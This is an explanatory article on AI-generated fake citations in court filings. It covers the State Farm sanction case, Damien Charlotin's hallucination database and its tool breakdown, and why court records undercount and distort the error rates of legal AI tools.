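In 2026, State Farm's lawyers cited invented cases in a homeowner's suit in Los Angeles. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reported that they admitted AI had generated the cases. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, the judge set the penalty one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar of California.

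One of the lawyers reviewed the filings and reported seven nonexistent cases across eight documents, along with wrong case names and false quotations. According to a commentary, Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, she had used Irys, a platform built for legal work, and had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself.

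Irys's current documentation describes a case law search that uses CourtListener, a free database, and a separate feature for checking citations. Brinsa cautions that this does not establish which features the lawyer had available or used. If neither was running, the model was in effect answering without retrieving sources, even though it was inside a legal product, and the invented cases are little evidence about retrieval. They are not evidence against Westlaw, which was apparently never connected.

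### The largest counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

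*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, published a more detailed count of the US entries.

| US entries, October 12, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries | 1,492 |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 885 (59%) |
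| Involving lawyers | 587 (39%) |
| Lawyer entries that name a tool | 117 |
| – ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| – Claude | 14 |
| – Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity | 14 |
| – a product sold to lawyers | roughly 30 to 40 |

Products sold to lawyers account for between a quarter and a third of the entries that name a tool (some name more than one), and general chatbots account for most of the rest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) similarly reports that people caught with hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. But four in five lawyer entries name no tool. If none of those involved a legal product, legal products were involved in about 5% of all lawyer entries. If all of them did, the share is more than 80%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data can't narrow the range.

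The database also records the type of error. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Vaquill AI did not total these across entries. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). This is one court's impression, based only on errors that someone noticed.

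Charlotin's labels seem fairly reliable where he has information to record. Stanford CIS (2025), a study of US lawyers in the database, started with 117 entries and dropped only three, because two actually involved people without lawyers and one was a duplicate. Other trackers use different rules, so their totals aren't comparable. For example, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), counts both suspected and confirmed cases.

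Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter had 117 so far when Robert interviewed him. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23. If he sorts cases by decision date, at least 33 of those belonged to earlier quarters, since the fourth had only 117. Judges may also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

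### What the records leave out

Charlotin's remarks show how hard it is to interpret the total. In July 2025, when he had listed 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). By November 2026 he had listed more than ten times as many, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Both remarks could be right, because the list could miss many cases and such cases could still be rare.

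Nobody knows how often people used AI, so nobody can calculate how often it led to errors in court filings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, and gets a rate of one in 41,000. The company acknowledges that this counts only the errors someone caught. A bigger problem is that the 40 million includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI. If people had used AI for legal research in 1% of the lawsuits, the rate would be about one in 420. If courts had also documented only 10% of the affected lawsuits, it would be one in 42. Both percentages are made up, but no one has published better ones.

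Invented cases are also much more likely to be noticed than misread ones, which Hicks says take a careful read to discover. In *Farris*, the judges had an unusual clue in the file name. In *Lacey*, Wilner looked up the cited decisions himself but at first questioned only two of the nine or so bad citations. The lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner learned the full extent of the errors only after he demanded an explanation.

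Some harmful errors involve no false citation. Hicks describes research by Harvey, the legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up. An opponent has no reason to complain about such a concession. Mistakes in private advice also rarely reach a judge, and a lawyer who corrects an error before filing leaves no record of it.

This probably makes research products look better than they should compared with chatbots, because courts are best at noticing invented cases, and retrieval mostly removes those.

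Even when a filing names a tool, the name usually comes from the person accused of the errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 Fifth Circuit case, the lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources, and according to Vaquill AI the court never found out which source had produced the errors. A lawyer facing sanctions has some reason to name a respected legal product, since using one sounds more careful than relying on a free chatbot. Others may not know which tool was responsible, like the lawyer in *Lacey*, who had used three tools and kept one set of notes.

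### How a better tool can have more court cases

The number of court cases linked to a tool depends on how many filings people prepare with it, how many of those contain errors, and how many of the faulty ones a court notices and writes about. The table gives these numbers for two hypothetical tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with the tool | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Filings with a serious error | 2,000 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
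| Share of faulty filings that become court cases | 2% | 2% |
| Court cases | 40 | 10 |

Tool A's errors have appeared in four times as many court cases as Tool B's, but its error rate is a fifth of Tool B's. A reader who knew how many filings each tool had been used for could adjust the case counts for usage, because courts catch the same share of both tools' errors.

That correction fails if the tools make different kinds of error. Suppose instead that people prepare 100,000 filings with each tool. Tool A invents a case in 1% of its filings, and courts catch 5% of those, or 50. Tool B never invents a case but misdescribes a real one in 4% of its filings, and courts catch only 0.5% of those, or 20. Courts still catch more filings prepared with Tool A, although its error rate is a quarter of Tool B's.

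To find out what courts miss, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings that nobody had complained about and read the cited cases, much as Blair and Maron sampled unretrieved documents. They would also need to know which tool, if any, the filer had used, and most filings don't disclose that.
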